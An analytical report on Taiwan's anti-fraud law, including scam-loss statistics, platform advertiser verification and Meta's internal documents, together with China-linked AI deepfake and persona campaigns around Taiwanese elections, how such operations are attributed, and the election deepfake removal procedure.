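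The break in the figures is easy to exploit. An image submitted to Cofacts joins the old series to the new one under a heading about the results of the DPP's anti-fraud "national team". It lists annual losses of NT$7.3 billion for 2022, NT$8.9 billion for 2023, NT$50.2 billion for 2024 and at least NT$80 billion for 2025.

The dashboard starts in the Act's first month, so it has no real baseline for the Act as a whole. Before-and-after comparisons are possible only for the platforms' verification duty, which began five months into the data, and for later measures.

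### Advertisements and intercepted money

Counts of scam advertisements by MODA, the digital ministry, have fallen even further than the losses. Late in 2025 the ministry told Reuters that scam investment advertisements were down by 96 per cent and those impersonating people by 94 per cent (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). If the ministry was measuring from the weekly peaks of 2024 (77,484 and 38,139), about 3,100 and 2,300 a week remained.

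The figures for reports and removals are running totals, so they can only rise. By July 2026 each removal cost about NT$111, according to the Central News Agency's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026). A removal means that somebody noticed the message, but the totals don't measure how many people saw it first or how many similar messages nobody reported.

A campaign that urges people to report fraud can raise these numbers even while it falls. Suppose gangs run 1,000 scam advertisements and the public reports 300 of them. After a publicity campaign, the gangs run 600 and the public reports 400. Reports have risen by a third, although the number of advertisements has fallen by 40 per cent.

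A similar effect may explain figures from the financial regulator, which counted 20,379 reports of scams on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2026, rising each quarter, according to SETN's *詐騙通報激增2萬件！金管會：與台股熱絡有關* (2026). The regulator attributed the rise partly to AI crawlers, programs that search the platforms for suspicious material and so find more of the scams already there. But it also thought that a booming stock market had attracted more gangs, which would mean a real increase in fraud.

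The same reasoning makes the fall in reported cases on the dashboard more convincing as evidence that fraud has declined. The government has been telling victims to contact the police for two years, which should have increased the number of reported cases, but it fell. Victims may have become more ashamed or more doubtful that reporting helps, but the figures contain no evidence of this.

The amount of money banks intercept is also ambiguous, because an increase could mean that clerks got better at spotting victims or that more victims came to the counter. Bank staff stopped 11,300 transfers worth nearly NT$7.6 billion in 2023 and 13,580 worth more than NT$10.1 billion in 2024, according to Anue. Comparing the money stopped with the money lost is more useful. According to the local news outlet 焦點時報, Taichung residents lost NT$4.9 billion in the first ten months of 2026, while police and their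 partners stopped about NT$1.1 billion, which is nearly a fifth of the money at risk.

Much of this work depends on bank clerks asking customers awkward questions. Chiu (2026), in *北市表揚警銀阻詐功臣 前8月攔阻逾12億元 選舉熱情成詐團誘餌*, describes a customer who believed an online cryptocurrency advertisement and tried to withdraw NT$6.6 million in cash from an HSBC branch. The fraud gang had told the customer to say the money was for an investment company, but staff called the police. Taipei pays clerks up to NT$10,000 for stopping a transfer of NT$100,000 or more.

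### Which scams fell

The cabinet's August 2026 comparison also breaks down the change by type of scam. This breakdown offers a rough test of the Act, because the duties on advertising should affect some types much more than others.

| Type of scam | Monthly cases since August 2024 | Monthly losses since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake investment | −83% | −89% |
| Fake buyer who deceives an online seller | −84% | −84% |
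| Fake romance that leads to an investment | −40% | −46% |
| Fake police officer or prosecutor | −18% | −35% |
| Online posts and one-page shops | +56% | +733% |

Investment scams relied heavily on advertisements. According to the interior ministry, when police looked at how victims had come across these scams in July 2024, Meta's advertisements accounted for 97.9 per cent and Google's for the rest. Scams by fake officials fell much less than investment scams. One would expect this difference if the advertising rules worked, because scams by fake officials usually start with a phone call and advertiser verification should do little to stop them.

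Fake-buyer scams don't fit the pattern. The scammers typically contact people who are already selling online, so they don't need advertisements, yet these scams fell as sharply as investment scams did. Some other measure must explain that drop, perhaps faster account freezes or better checks on online marketplaces, and it may also have reduced investment scams.

Investment fraud still causes large losses, and there are signs that it is increasing again. SETN's *不只騙光存款！詐團「逼解保單、抵押房產」狂撈39.3億 刑事局出手了* (2026) reports that police were still warning in October 2026 that gangs persuade people to cash in insurance policies and mortgage their homes. Taichung police said in November that investment scams had recently increased, although the city's losses for the year had fallen by 44 per cent. A CNMA headline at the end of October put the national fall in losses at 28.9 per cent on the year, compared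 with 47 per cent in June. The headline does not give the months compared, so this is only weak evidence that progress has slowed.

### Where the scammers went

The only category that grew was online posts and one-page shops, which are websites with a single sales page. Lu reports that these fraudsters sell pomelos, passion fruit, household goods and electronics, often in the name of a real farmer or small shop. These scams do not need images of celebrities. According to Anue, a 2026 report by Gogolook, a Taiwanese company that sells anti-fraud software, found that 48 per cent of scam advertisements on social media concerned shopping, 23.6 per cent farm produce, 19.1 per cent religion and only 9.2 per cent investment.

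Some of these scams avoid paid advertising. Before the November 2026 elections, a teacher in the city of Kaohsiung saw a post on Threads offering free campaign merchandise for NT$40 in postage. A fake marketplace link then led to a request to "verify" an account. Someone posing as a bank employee talked the teacher through 32 transfers in about six hours, and the teacher lost NT$1.39 million. Police received 87 such cases in October, with losses of NT$19.1 million, according to 報新聞's *刑事局示警競選小物詐騙 10月87件財損1,911萬元* (2026). Because the bait was an ordinary post, the advertiser checks did not apply to it.

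This displacement is real but small in money terms. Losses in June 2026 averaged about NT$157 million a day. Shopping scams accounted for around 9 per cent of this, or NT$14 million, up from less than NT$2 million two years earlier. Over the same period, daily losses to investment scams fell from NT$200–300 million to about NT$30 million. The growth in shopping scams therefore offset roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the fall in investment scam losses.

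Gangs can't have produced the national fall just by moving from Facebook to another platform either, because the dashboard counts victims wherever the scam began. But the harm to the public may have changed more than the losses have, since a family is more likely to come across a fake fruit seller than to hand its savings to a fake broker.

Displacement abroad is a bigger problem, and the dashboard does not measure it. Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once. Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters show that after the company began verifying advertisers in Taiwan, blocking an unverified advertiser there led its system to show the same advertisements more often to people elsewhere. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue moved to the remaining countries and the harm would move too. Part of any fall in Taiwan's losses may therefore have come at other countries'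 expense.

### What Meta's documents add

The same documents provide the best evidence that the Act itself changed a platform's behaviour. Meta's policy was to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Its staff calculated that fines in Taiwan could exceed the company's entire profit there, and it hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline. Taipei Times reported that when a reporter tried to place test scam advertisements in 2025, Meta's system blocked them in Taiwan and Singapore, which both require verification.

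Meta's own tests found that verification reduced scam advertisements in those two countries by as much as 29 per cent, a useful effect but far smaller than the ministry's 96 per cent. Meta's figure covers the immediate effect on scam advertisements in general, while the ministry's covers investment advertisements over a longer period. During that period the ministry also opened its reporting site and began scanning Meta's platform with its own AI system. Verification could have become more effective over time, or the other measures could have caused most of the decline.

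The ministry's count may also make Meta look better than it should. In Japan, according to the documents, Meta staff repeatedly searched its public Ad Library for the words and celebrity names that people used there to find scams, then deleted the fraudulent advertisements that came up, to make such material "not findable" by regulators and journalists. Meta later added the method to a global playbook for dealing with regulators. Taiwan is not among the countries Reuters names, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that deleting an advertisement from the library also removes it from the platform. Even so, a platform can more easily influence a count based on searching it than a count of victims at police stations.

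Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements on Meta's platforms had also fallen by 58 per cent worldwide over 18 months (Horwitz and Tham, 2025). If Taiwan had merely shared in that decline, its weekly peak of investment advertisements would have fallen to about 32,500, ten times what the ministry's percentage implies. User reports and official scans are different measures, but the comparison suggests that something particular to Taiwan made a large difference.

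### Arrests and other countries

Arrests could also have reduced fraud, even if platforms had done nothing. Police had arrested 696 suspects in two operations against money laundering and scam networks by June 2026, according to the Central News Agency's *刑事局打詐淨流、清碼逮696嫌 卓榮泰高度肯定* (2026). The Act's longer sentences apply only to crimes committed after they took effect, so any deterrence so far would have come mostly from the threat of those sentences.

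Raids on the compounds in Southeast Asia from which many gangs work might also have cut the supply of scams. If that were the main cause, neighbouring countries should have benefited as well, and their results for 2025 differ widely:

- Singapore, which also requires verification, had 27.6 per cent fewer cases and 17.9 per cent lower losses, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Scams by people posing as government officials more than doubled.
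- Hong Kong, where regulators dropped a plan to make platforms verify financial advertisers, had 2.9 per cent fewer fraud cases, but online investment scams rose by nearly 60 per cent, according to TVB News' *Fraud cases in Hong Kong fell by 2.9 percent last year* (2026).
- Japan, which did not require verification either, had record losses, up by 62.8 per cent. Losses to investment scams on social media rose by 46.3 per cent, according to BrokersView's *Japan's 2025 Fraud Crisis Exposes Risks of Social Media Hype* (2026).

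The pattern suggests that verification helped and that a regional crackdown was not the only cause. But Hong Kong and Japan are poor control groups. Each police force counts fraud differently, different gangs may target different countries, and Meta's documents imply that some advertisements blocked in Taiwan went to places without verification. Such rerouting would make Taiwan look better and its neighbours worse, so the gap between them would overstate what the rule achieved.

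### Independent evaluation

The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates and audits officials, studied the anti-fraud effort up to May 2024, just before the Act. Public education had reached 330 million contacts in 2023, about 14 for every resident, without effectively curbing the growth in fraud. Between June 2022 and January 2023, agencies sent 97.9 million warning texts, according to the Executive Yuan, while fraud stayed at a high level. The study criticised the indicators for this work because they rewarded volume and showed no causal link between a measure and its result. It recommended basing policy on evidence of what works.

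That criticism predates the dashboard, which does measure harm. It still applies to totals of reports and removals, and to the official percentages for the Act as a whole. None of these figures has a control group, such as similar users or advertisers whom the rules did not cover. Meta's tests may have had one, but Reuters does not describe their design. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing the tests.

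Data from Gogolook's caller-identification app, Whoscall, do not depend on victims, police or the ministry. Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the app recorded about 25 million scam calls and texts in Taiwan in 2025, 37 per cent fewer than in 2024 and the steepest decline among the Asian countries it covers. Gogolook credited government policy. It has a commercial interest in the subject, but a vendor of anti-fraud software would more naturally exaggerate the threat than play it down. The figure supports a real fall in attempted fraud by phone and text, which verifying advertisers does not directly affect.

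### How much of the fraud uses AI

No figure is readily available for the share of Taiwanese fraud that involves AI. Published breakdowns sort cases by the story the victim was told. In June 2026, online shopping made up 29 per cent of cases, fake investment 11 per cent and investment through a false romance 8 per cent, according to SETN. Any of these might involve a cloned voice or an AI-written message. Police list AI fraud and payments in virtual assets among their remaining challenges, according to the Central News Agency's *打詐見效 刑事局：仍有虛擬金流、AI詐騙挑戰* (2026).

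Huang and Lee, writing for Focus Taiwan, describe a case in which a fake bank officer called a woman in her sixties and passed her to what looked like a police station. AI-generated videos of "officials" then convinced her to hand over NT$20 million.

Fraud involving AI can be counted, at least roughly. In the United States, the FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of US$893 million, according to Coinlive. The count is probably too low, because it depends on victims realising that a face or voice was false. Taiwan has no equivalent count, and its totals combine fraud with and without AI, so the fall in losses cannot show whether the Act's rules on deepfakes helped.

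## How have China-linked operations used AI against Taiwan?

Between the presidential election of January 2024 and the local elections of November 2026, operators linked to China used AI mostly to produce ordinary propaganda more cheaply and in greater volume. They made short mocking videos, rewritten articles and fake personas with faces and hobbies. Investigators usually have only the posts and accounts to work from when establishing who made them. The evidence that much of this material came from China is fairly good, but the evidence that the Chinese state ordered it is weaker.

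### The 2024 presidential election

In November 2023, two months before the vote, videos circulated in which President Tsai Ing-wen seemed to say that the government had helped develop software for investing in digital currencies. Her mouth was blurry and her voice unfamiliar, according to The Japan Times (2023), and she used a term common in China but rare in Taiwan. The Criminal Investigation Bureau judged the footage almost certainly a deepfake and thought Chinese agents might have made it. The vocabulary suggests an author from the mainland, but a fraud gang with mainland members could also have made a false investment advertisement like this one.

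Another deepfake made US congressman Rob Wittman appear to support particular Taiwanese candidates. Its maker dubbed over a 2022 interview with a local television station in the Washington area, in which Wittman had discussed Ukraine and sanctions on Russia. His lips sometimes didn't match the words, but Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* points out that few Taiwanese viewers knew what he looked or sounded like, so they had little chance of noticing.

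The clearest link to China in that campaign involved the cruder material. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, identified at least two operators from China, one of them probably connected to Spamouflage, also called Dragonbridge, which they describe as the Chinese Communist Party's largest network of fake accounts. It used AI-generated news anchors to promote *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, the digital book of insults that appeared just before the vote. According to ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, the effect on the election was probably minimal, thanks mostly to Taiwan's civil society and partly to the government. Google also documented the campaign. Jao (2026), in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, quotes a finding that it had "practically no engagement from organic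 users". If so few real people responded, the campaign was a weak test of Taiwan's resilience.

Hung and colleagues expected AI-written text and short videos to become more common than deepfakes of politicians. Fact-checkers had already found short videos on YouTube and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that matched scripts from content farms and used a synthetic voice.

### Uncertain authors in 2025

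In July and August 2025, Taiwanese voters decided whether to remove a group of opposition legislators from office. Manipulated videos showed former president Tsai Ing-wen endorsing the recall. They drew thousands of interactions, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025), an entry in an incident database that uses AI to write its summaries. Experts and officials suspected a coordinated campaign, possibly Chinese. The motive is unclear because Beijing opposed the recall, while the videos showed a popular figure supporting it. They may have been meant to anger the recall's opponents into voting, or an overeager supporter of the recall may have made them.

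The evidence for another operation around the same vote is firmer. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites. According to NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, the accounts published 91 posts with the same slogan, "I am Taiwanese, and I oppose pan-green". Pan-green is the camp led by the DPP. The shared wording is good evidence that the accounts were working together, but copying a slogan does not require AI.

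The KMT chose a new chair in October 2025. The early favourite was Hau Lung-bin, a former Taipei mayor, according to Mandarin Peel's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election*. A deepfake then circulated of Hau kissing a city councillor, and people inside the KMT accused China of interfering. Wu and Lu's *AI Deepfake Sparks Debates over Chinese Interference in KMT Chair Election* calls this a rare claim for the party. Hau's rivals and their supporters also had a reason to embarrass him, so the video's content does little to identify its maker. The accusation does show that suspicion of Beijing extends beyond the DPP and its allies.

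Some AI fakes flatter Taiwan. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Artificial Applause* describes YouTube channels on which AI narrators told stories of Taiwanese doctors miraculously curing distinguished foreigners. From April 2025 the same channels also invented diplomatic events at which officials of democratic countries praised Taiwan and scolded Chinese diplomats. Beijing is unlikely to have sponsored these stories, and their makers may have just wanted advertising revenue from patriotic viewers. Because hostile content farms appear to use similar production methods, AI narration and stock footage are not reliable signs of Chinese propaganda.

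### The noxparable videos

In August 2026 the DPP warned that China might use AI to impersonate Taiwanese social media users, target groups of voters and release fabricated recordings or scandals shortly before election day (Radio Free Asia, *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow*, 2026). By then, the largest video campaign investigators documented had been running for more than a year.

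In the last week before Taiwan's nine-in-one local elections, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and The Reporter, an independent Taiwanese news outlet, published a joint investigation into China's use of AI deepfakes to influence the vote. They found that a network linked to China had posted more than 500 fake videos aimed at the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) over the past year. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. The videos had received tens of millions of views across several platforms since May 2025, with more than half of those views in the last four months, according to 洪 (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*.

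The makers mixed ridicule with accusation. They put President Lai Ching-te in a McDonald's uniform and in children's clothes, and they put Tsai into pop dances. Other videos claimed that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, which the Presidential Office denied. Another revived a rumour that Tsai had faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics, a claim the university had rejected in 2019. The most widely shared deepfake put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and took legal action. The makers portrayed some KMT candidates more favourably, including Ko Chih-en, who appeared in an invented classroom fight with Shen.

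The drug video seems to meet the election act's definition of a deepfake. The McDonald's video is too obviously a joke to meet it, but hundreds of such jokes might still lower a politician's standing. The experts the investigators consulted thought the campaign also aimed to crowd out policy debate, deepen social divisions and weaken trust in democracy.

The investigators linked some of the accounts that spread the videos to Borderless, a Chinese company that the NSB had earlier accused of running influence operations against Taiwan.

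What appears to be the same company was also linked to a case that didn't involve a candidate. On 28 April 2026, a university student on a scooter hit a police officer from behind in the southern city of Tainan, and a tour bus then ran over and killed the officer. Security-camera footage that later spread online appeared to show the student repeatedly checking the scooter for damage and ignoring the dying officer. Internet users tracked the student down and hurled abuse. The Taiwan FactCheck Center established that the footage had been altered with AI, and Doublethink Lab traced it to a suspected source, a Chinese content farm called 無邊界集團 ("Borderless Group"), as the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported in July.

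A Taiwanese psychological operations officer had described this method to The Cipher Brief (2025), saying that Chinese operators sometimes re-edit raw local footage so that it seems to come from within Taiwan, and that AI had greatly improved the quality of such material. The Tainan clip added only a few false seconds to a real accident, so anyone who checked the date, place or victims would have found them correct.

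### Invented people

In January 2026, videos appeared in which AI-generated girls, presented as students at Taipei's Jianguo High School, spoke in favour of unification with China. Their accents were convincingly Taiwanese, but Jianguo admits only boys, and viewers ridiculed the videos, according to OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Deepfake Videos for Political Propaganda Targeting Taiwan* (2026). The videos suggest that their makers had a good voice model but knew little about Taipei. Because the girls were not real people, the election act's deepfake rules would not cover the videos.

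Researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States worked with Doublethink Lab to study suspicious accounts in October and November 2026. They used a Vanderbilt tool that compares vocabulary, tone and language patterns to tell automated accounts from human ones. The New York Times published their findings, and webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) summarises them.

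Some accounts posted about food, animals and celebrities and gradually added messages in favour of China and unification. Some spent months posting provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram, then turned to politics on Threads as the election approached. Others seemed to support the DPP but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that spread Beijing's message. The researchers called one type "cyberborgs" because human operators wrote the posts and AI supplied the images. Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, said AI was making it easier to create online identities that could gain credibility within a social network.

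A reverse image search can often expose older fake accounts that use a stranger's photograph by finding the original. AI-generated faces avoid this weakness because there is no original to find. An operator can also generate the same invented person at a café, on a beach and with a cat, which makes the account look like it belongs to a real person.

Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta in the weeks before the vote, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report. Nearly all were less than four months old. In one report, the government examined 2,400 of them and found 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, a sign that somebody had created them in bulk. It concluded that operators in China or Russia had created them, probably to influence the election.

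Meta removed the same accounts but described them in much less alarming terms. It said its systems had already disabled many, most had no followers and none had posted about the election. An official, however, told Reuters about accounts that first shared posts on subjects such as fortune-telling, then attacked the government and candidates, and finally announced that they would not vote. These can hardly be the same accounts, unless Meta defines election posts very narrowly. The official may have been describing other accounts under investigation, and the flagged ones may have been an unused reserve. Spammers and fraudsters also use bulk-made accounts, and the report's conclusion about motive seems to depend heavily on when the flagged accounts appeared.

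Officials also told Meta about a smaller, more active group of about 260 accounts. These had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly attacking DPP politicians and policies, which drew 2.35 million interactions such as comments and shares. Some of the videos accused Shen of having bullied other students, which Shen denies. The noxparable videos may overlap with this group, since both sets attack the same people at the same time, so adding the two totals could count some videos twice.

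On 4 December, six days after the vote, Doublethink Lab reported that suspected China-linked accounts had published thousands of Threads posts aimed at the election. Most of the accounts criticised the DPP, and posts from 100 of them attracted more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). By contrast, almost nobody followed the 2,700 accounts. The finding may overlap with the Vanderbilt study, in which Doublethink Lab was also a partner, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

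### How operators produce the material

Early in 2026, a Chinese content farm provided rare direct evidence of how its content is produced when it published an article that still contained a line from the instructions to an AI model. The instruction was to rewrite the article for Taiwanese readers, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, in no more than 500 words and without losing historical accuracy. The line disappeared within two minutes, but a team led by Austin Wang, a political scientist who studies content farms, found it in the post's editing history.

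Jao argues that the prompt is better evidence of an operation aimed at Taiwan than traditional characters alone, because readers elsewhere also use those characters. The prompt also shows that the farm did not always ask for falsehoods. Accurate history articles can attract readers to a farm that turns to politics before an election, a pattern Wang has described. The prompt does not show who paid for the article or how much of its content the farm produces with AI.

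Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security obtained nearly 400 pages of internal documents belonging to GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company with ties to the government. GoLaxy monitors social networks, identifies influential users and sells technology for shaping public opinion. It had apparently already run AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Taipei Times, citing the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that the documents also covered propaganda for Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election.

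Company documents are better evidence of what a company wants to sell than of what it can do, since firms exaggerate to customers and to themselves. The Vanderbilt researchers had found that GoLaxy was exploring "hyper-targeting", the mass production of messages for people with particular views. When they studied accounts aimed at the 2026 election, they found no evidence of it. It could still have been used, because outsiders have difficulty seeing a message that reaches only a few hundred chosen people.

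Meta and OpenAI, the two companies with the best view of covert accounts, have each documented only part of the problem. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had disrupted a network from China that targeted Taiwan through Facebook pages. The operators used Taiwanese proxy addresses to appear to connect from Taiwan, and spent US$15,000 on advertisements while posing as ordinary advertisers. Jao notes that this network seems to have relied on manual work. OpenAI reported in February and June on Chinese operations that used language models to write content and plan campaigns, but these targeted Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and policy debates in the United States.

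Some of the most effective material may need no AI. During Chinese military drills around Taiwan in December 2025, a Communist Party news outlet posted a 51-second video on Douyin in which the KMT's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, accused Lai of leading Taiwan's 23 million people towards death. Her remarks were genuine, and the clip soon appeared on Facebook and YouTube. The Reuters investigation that reported the clip, carried by Malay Mail (2026), used data from the research group IORG and found that Chinese state media increasingly promote Taiwanese critics of the DPP. Such clips are free to make, give fact-checkers nothing to correct, and fall outside the deepfake rules.

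### What each clue can establish

Investigators attribute an operation in steps. They may show that one operator runs a set of accounts, then that the operator is in China, and then that a government or party office gave the orders. Strong evidence for one step may be worthless for the next.

Many accounts that spread the videos claimed to be in Taiwan but used simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. This is decent evidence that the person typing learned to write on the mainland, or perhaps in Singapore or Malaysia, but it doesn't show who employs them. AI is also making the clue less reliable. The content farm's prompt included an instruction to convert text into Taiwanese style, which would remove the clue, and a Taiwanese prankster who uses a Chinese model may get mainland vocabulary without noticing.

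About 74 per cent of the 2,400 Threads accounts in the government's analysis listed China as their location, a quarter listed none, and 1 per cent, about two dozen accounts, listed Russia. Many of the accounts around noxparable also showed a location in mainland China or Hong Kong. Operators who want to pass as Taiwanese have good reason to hide this, so a visible Chinese location suggests that they were careless or that someone made the accounts for another purpose. The Meta network, by contrast, hid its location behind Taiwanese addresses.

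VPNs weaken this clue further, so the police would not say whether the election disinformation came from China. Chew reports that the police still concluded that foreign forces were using disinformation to interfere in the vote, and found that a high proportion of false posts on other subjects came from foreign addresses.

The accounts behind the noxparable videos posted mostly during office hours. Vanderbilt's researchers saw the same pattern in some of the accounts they studied, and the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported in July 2026 on a network of about 300 Threads bots that posted to a fixed schedule. Posting during office hours suggests paid staff, because hobbyists post in the evening. But China and Taiwan share a time zone, so a public relations firm in Taipei would produce the same pattern as an office in Beijing. Public holidays would be a better test. If a group of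 accounts stops posting during China's National Day week in October but keeps posting through Taiwan's holidays, a Taiwanese office becomes a much less likely explanation.

Investigators can learn much more from a named company than from a time zone, because they can look up its owners and customers. Borderless's links to both the noxparable accounts and the Tainan footage make it unlikely that either was a one-off prank, but they don't show whether the company acted on orders, sold a service or chased traffic. The claim that it works for the Chinese state comes from the NSB, which is part of the government the videos attack, and journalists who repeat the claim are not a second source. The bureau may well be right. Its January 2026 report, according to Taipei Times, describes a system in which party, government, military and private companies pool their resources, and hired firms would fit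 that description.

The network Meta identified paid for its advertisements in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and New Taiwan dollars. The yuan payments suggest that someone had a mainland Chinese bank account or payment service. The payments in New Taiwan dollars might point to a local partner, or to a foreign operator who had bought access to a local account. The payment records matter more than the currency because they should include a name. Only the platform, the payment company and investigators with a court order can see that name, so the public has to rely on Meta's conclusion. Meta does have a reason to be careful, because falsely accusing Chinese customers could cost it money.

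Identical slogans, clusters of similar usernames and accounts that promote one another make a common operator likely. Jao wants platforms to publish more about such behaviour than which actor they blocked, including how the accounts cooperate and how several campaigns push one story in the same short period. Such evidence also remains more useful than spelling mistakes when operators use AI, because a model can vary every sentence but somebody must still decide when hundreds of accounts will start discussing the same candidate.

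By these standards, Meta's takedown has the best evidence of a Chinese origin but little sign of AI. The noxparable campaign undoubtedly used AI, and several independent clues place much of it in China. There is strong evidence that the 2,700 Threads accounts were created in bulk, but only weak evidence that their purpose was political. The evidence is weaker still for a coordinated wave of fake Facebook posts in June 2026. In Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026), a cybersecurity expert called the wave a suspected Chinese rehearsal for the November vote, but the posts alone can hardly prove that intention.

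Beijing has long denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation, but it has not explained the payments, the company links or the accounts. Its Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond when Reuters asked about the flagged accounts, and it gave no immediate comment on the NSB's figures in October.

### The official count

The NSB counted more than 2.5 million items in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.69 million in the same months of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 188,000 to 278,000. Full-year totals had grown by only 7 per cent, from 2.159 million in 2024 to 2.314 million in 2025, so the 2026 increase is a real acceleration. A local election is an obvious reason for it, although 2025 had recall votes.

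Sources give different figures for earlier growth. Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports an increase of 74 per cent since 2023. If that refers to the 2025 total, the 2023 figure was about 1.33 million and the rise in 2024 was 62 per cent. The Taipei Times headline *Disinformation doubled last year* implies a rise of 100 per cent in 2024. The bureau may have revised its numbers, or the headline may refer to another measure.

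It is also unclear what the bureau counts as an item. English-language reports variously call the items "disinformation", "controversial" messages and information that is "disputed or false". But a true but misleading clip, or an opinion that the government dislikes, can be controversial without being false. News coverage of the count does not explain whether the bureau would include the genuine video of Cheng when a state outlet spreads it, or how the bureau decides that a post came from China when the police often cannot.

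The coverage also does not explain how the bureau counts copies. Its October report lists coordinated comment flooding among China's tactics, along with content farms, fake accounts and AI-generated videos, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). If every copied comment counts separately, 1,000 bots that each post ten times a day would add 900,000 items in three months, more than the whole increase between the two years. Better detection would also raise the count. AI makes both problems worse, because operators can use it to publish a thousand slightly different versions of a comment and agencies can use it to find them.

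The bureau also says that China uses AI to collect information on candidates, policies and polls, and then to plan its messages. The bureau may have supporting intelligence that it cannot publish, but the count does not support this claim because it does not separate AI-made items from those written by people.

Even a perfect count would measure effort. The 2026 cases show how little the number of posts or accounts reveals about the size of an audience:

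| Material | Amount | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Items counted by the NSB, January–September 2026 | More than 2.5 million | No figure in news coverage |
| Threads accounts flagged by officials | Nearly 2,700 | Most had no followers, according to Meta |
| AI-generated videos reported to Meta | More than 2,150 | 2.35 million interactions |
| noxparable videos | More than 500 | Tens of millions of views |
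| Threads accounts studied by Doublethink Lab | 100 | More than 25 million views |

The videos reported to Meta averaged roughly 1,100 interactions. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the comparable videos averaged about 40,000 views. A few hundred videos that people wanted to watch therefore reached a far larger audience than thousands of accounts with no followers. Those videos would add only a few hundred to the NSB's total.

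View counts are also flawed, because one person may watch a video several times, some viewers live outside Taiwan, and bots can inflate the number. A viewer may also find the McDonald's video funny and still vote for the DPP. Surveys and experiments are needed to test whether such material changes what people believe. The bureau could still make its figure much more useful by publishing a sample of the items it counted, with its reason for tracing each one to China and the number of views each received.

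## How do the election deepfake rules work, and why were they so little used?

Since June 2023, candidates in Taiwan who appear in a deepfake have had a legal right to have it removed within two days, if the police first certify it as fake. By May 2026, almost three years later, the Central Election Commission (CEC) had not received a single removal request, despite a presidential election, a round of recall votes and many faked videos of politicians. The rules protect a small group of people for a few months at a time, and candidates have to start the process and pay for the test themselves. They also had quicker ways to respond. Before the November 2026 vote, a new government website cut the final step to about an hour for one well-prepared campaign.

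### From complaint to removal

The rules began in December 2022, when the interior ministry sent the cabinet draft amendments to prevent foreign intervention in elections and ban the use of deepfakes to sway results, Taipei Times reported. The legislature amended both election acts a little over five months later. The resulting rules are narrower than a ban. They create a removal procedure, which only the people concerned can start, and lengthen the maximum sentence for spreading deepfakes of candidates.

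Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act sets out the procedure for local and legislative elections and for recalls. Article 47-3 of the presidential election act repeats it, with the same fines, in the text published by the Taipei City Government. The steps are as follows:

1. A candidate who learns of a deepfake of their own voice or image, on air or online, fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police to examine it. People who intend to stand, officials facing a recall and the leader of a recall petition can do the same.
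2. If the police find that the clip is a deepfake, the candidate sends their report to the broadcaster or platform with a written request, and a copy to the election commission in charge of the contest.
3. The company has two days from receiving the request. A broadcaster must stop airing the clip, and a platform must restrict access to it or remove it.
4. For six months the company must keep the clip, the details of anyone who paid to publish it and the related network records. If there is a lawsuit, it must keep them until three months after the final judgment.

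A candidate can apply for the police examination only from the day of the official election notice to the day before the vote. The authorities can fine a company up to NT$10 million for ignoring a valid request, and can repeat the fine until it complies. Failing to keep the records carries a fine of up to NT$2 million or twice the price of the advertisement, according to the Taipei City Government's text of the local election act.

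The Fraud Act's 24-hour deadline for scam advertisements is much stricter, and no laboratory has to examine the advertisement first. A deepfake of Jensen Huang recommending shares should therefore come down sooner than one of a candidate confessing to bribery. The difference is justified because a genuine recording of a candidate may contain information voters need, and without a test, any candidate could have an embarrassing recording removed in the last week of the campaign by calling it fake.

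The two-day deadline is too long for the days when a fake could do the most damage. Taiwan votes on a Saturday, so a platform that receives a request on Friday can legally wait until the polls have closed to comply. If the fake appears on polling day, the candidate can no longer apply for the examination.

### The criminal clause

Article 104 of the same act punishes anyone who spreads falsehoods capable of causing harm in order to get a candidate elected or defeated or to influence a recall. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven for a deepfake of a candidate or of someone involved in a recall. If the motive is profit, either maximum rises by half, and the court can add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million.

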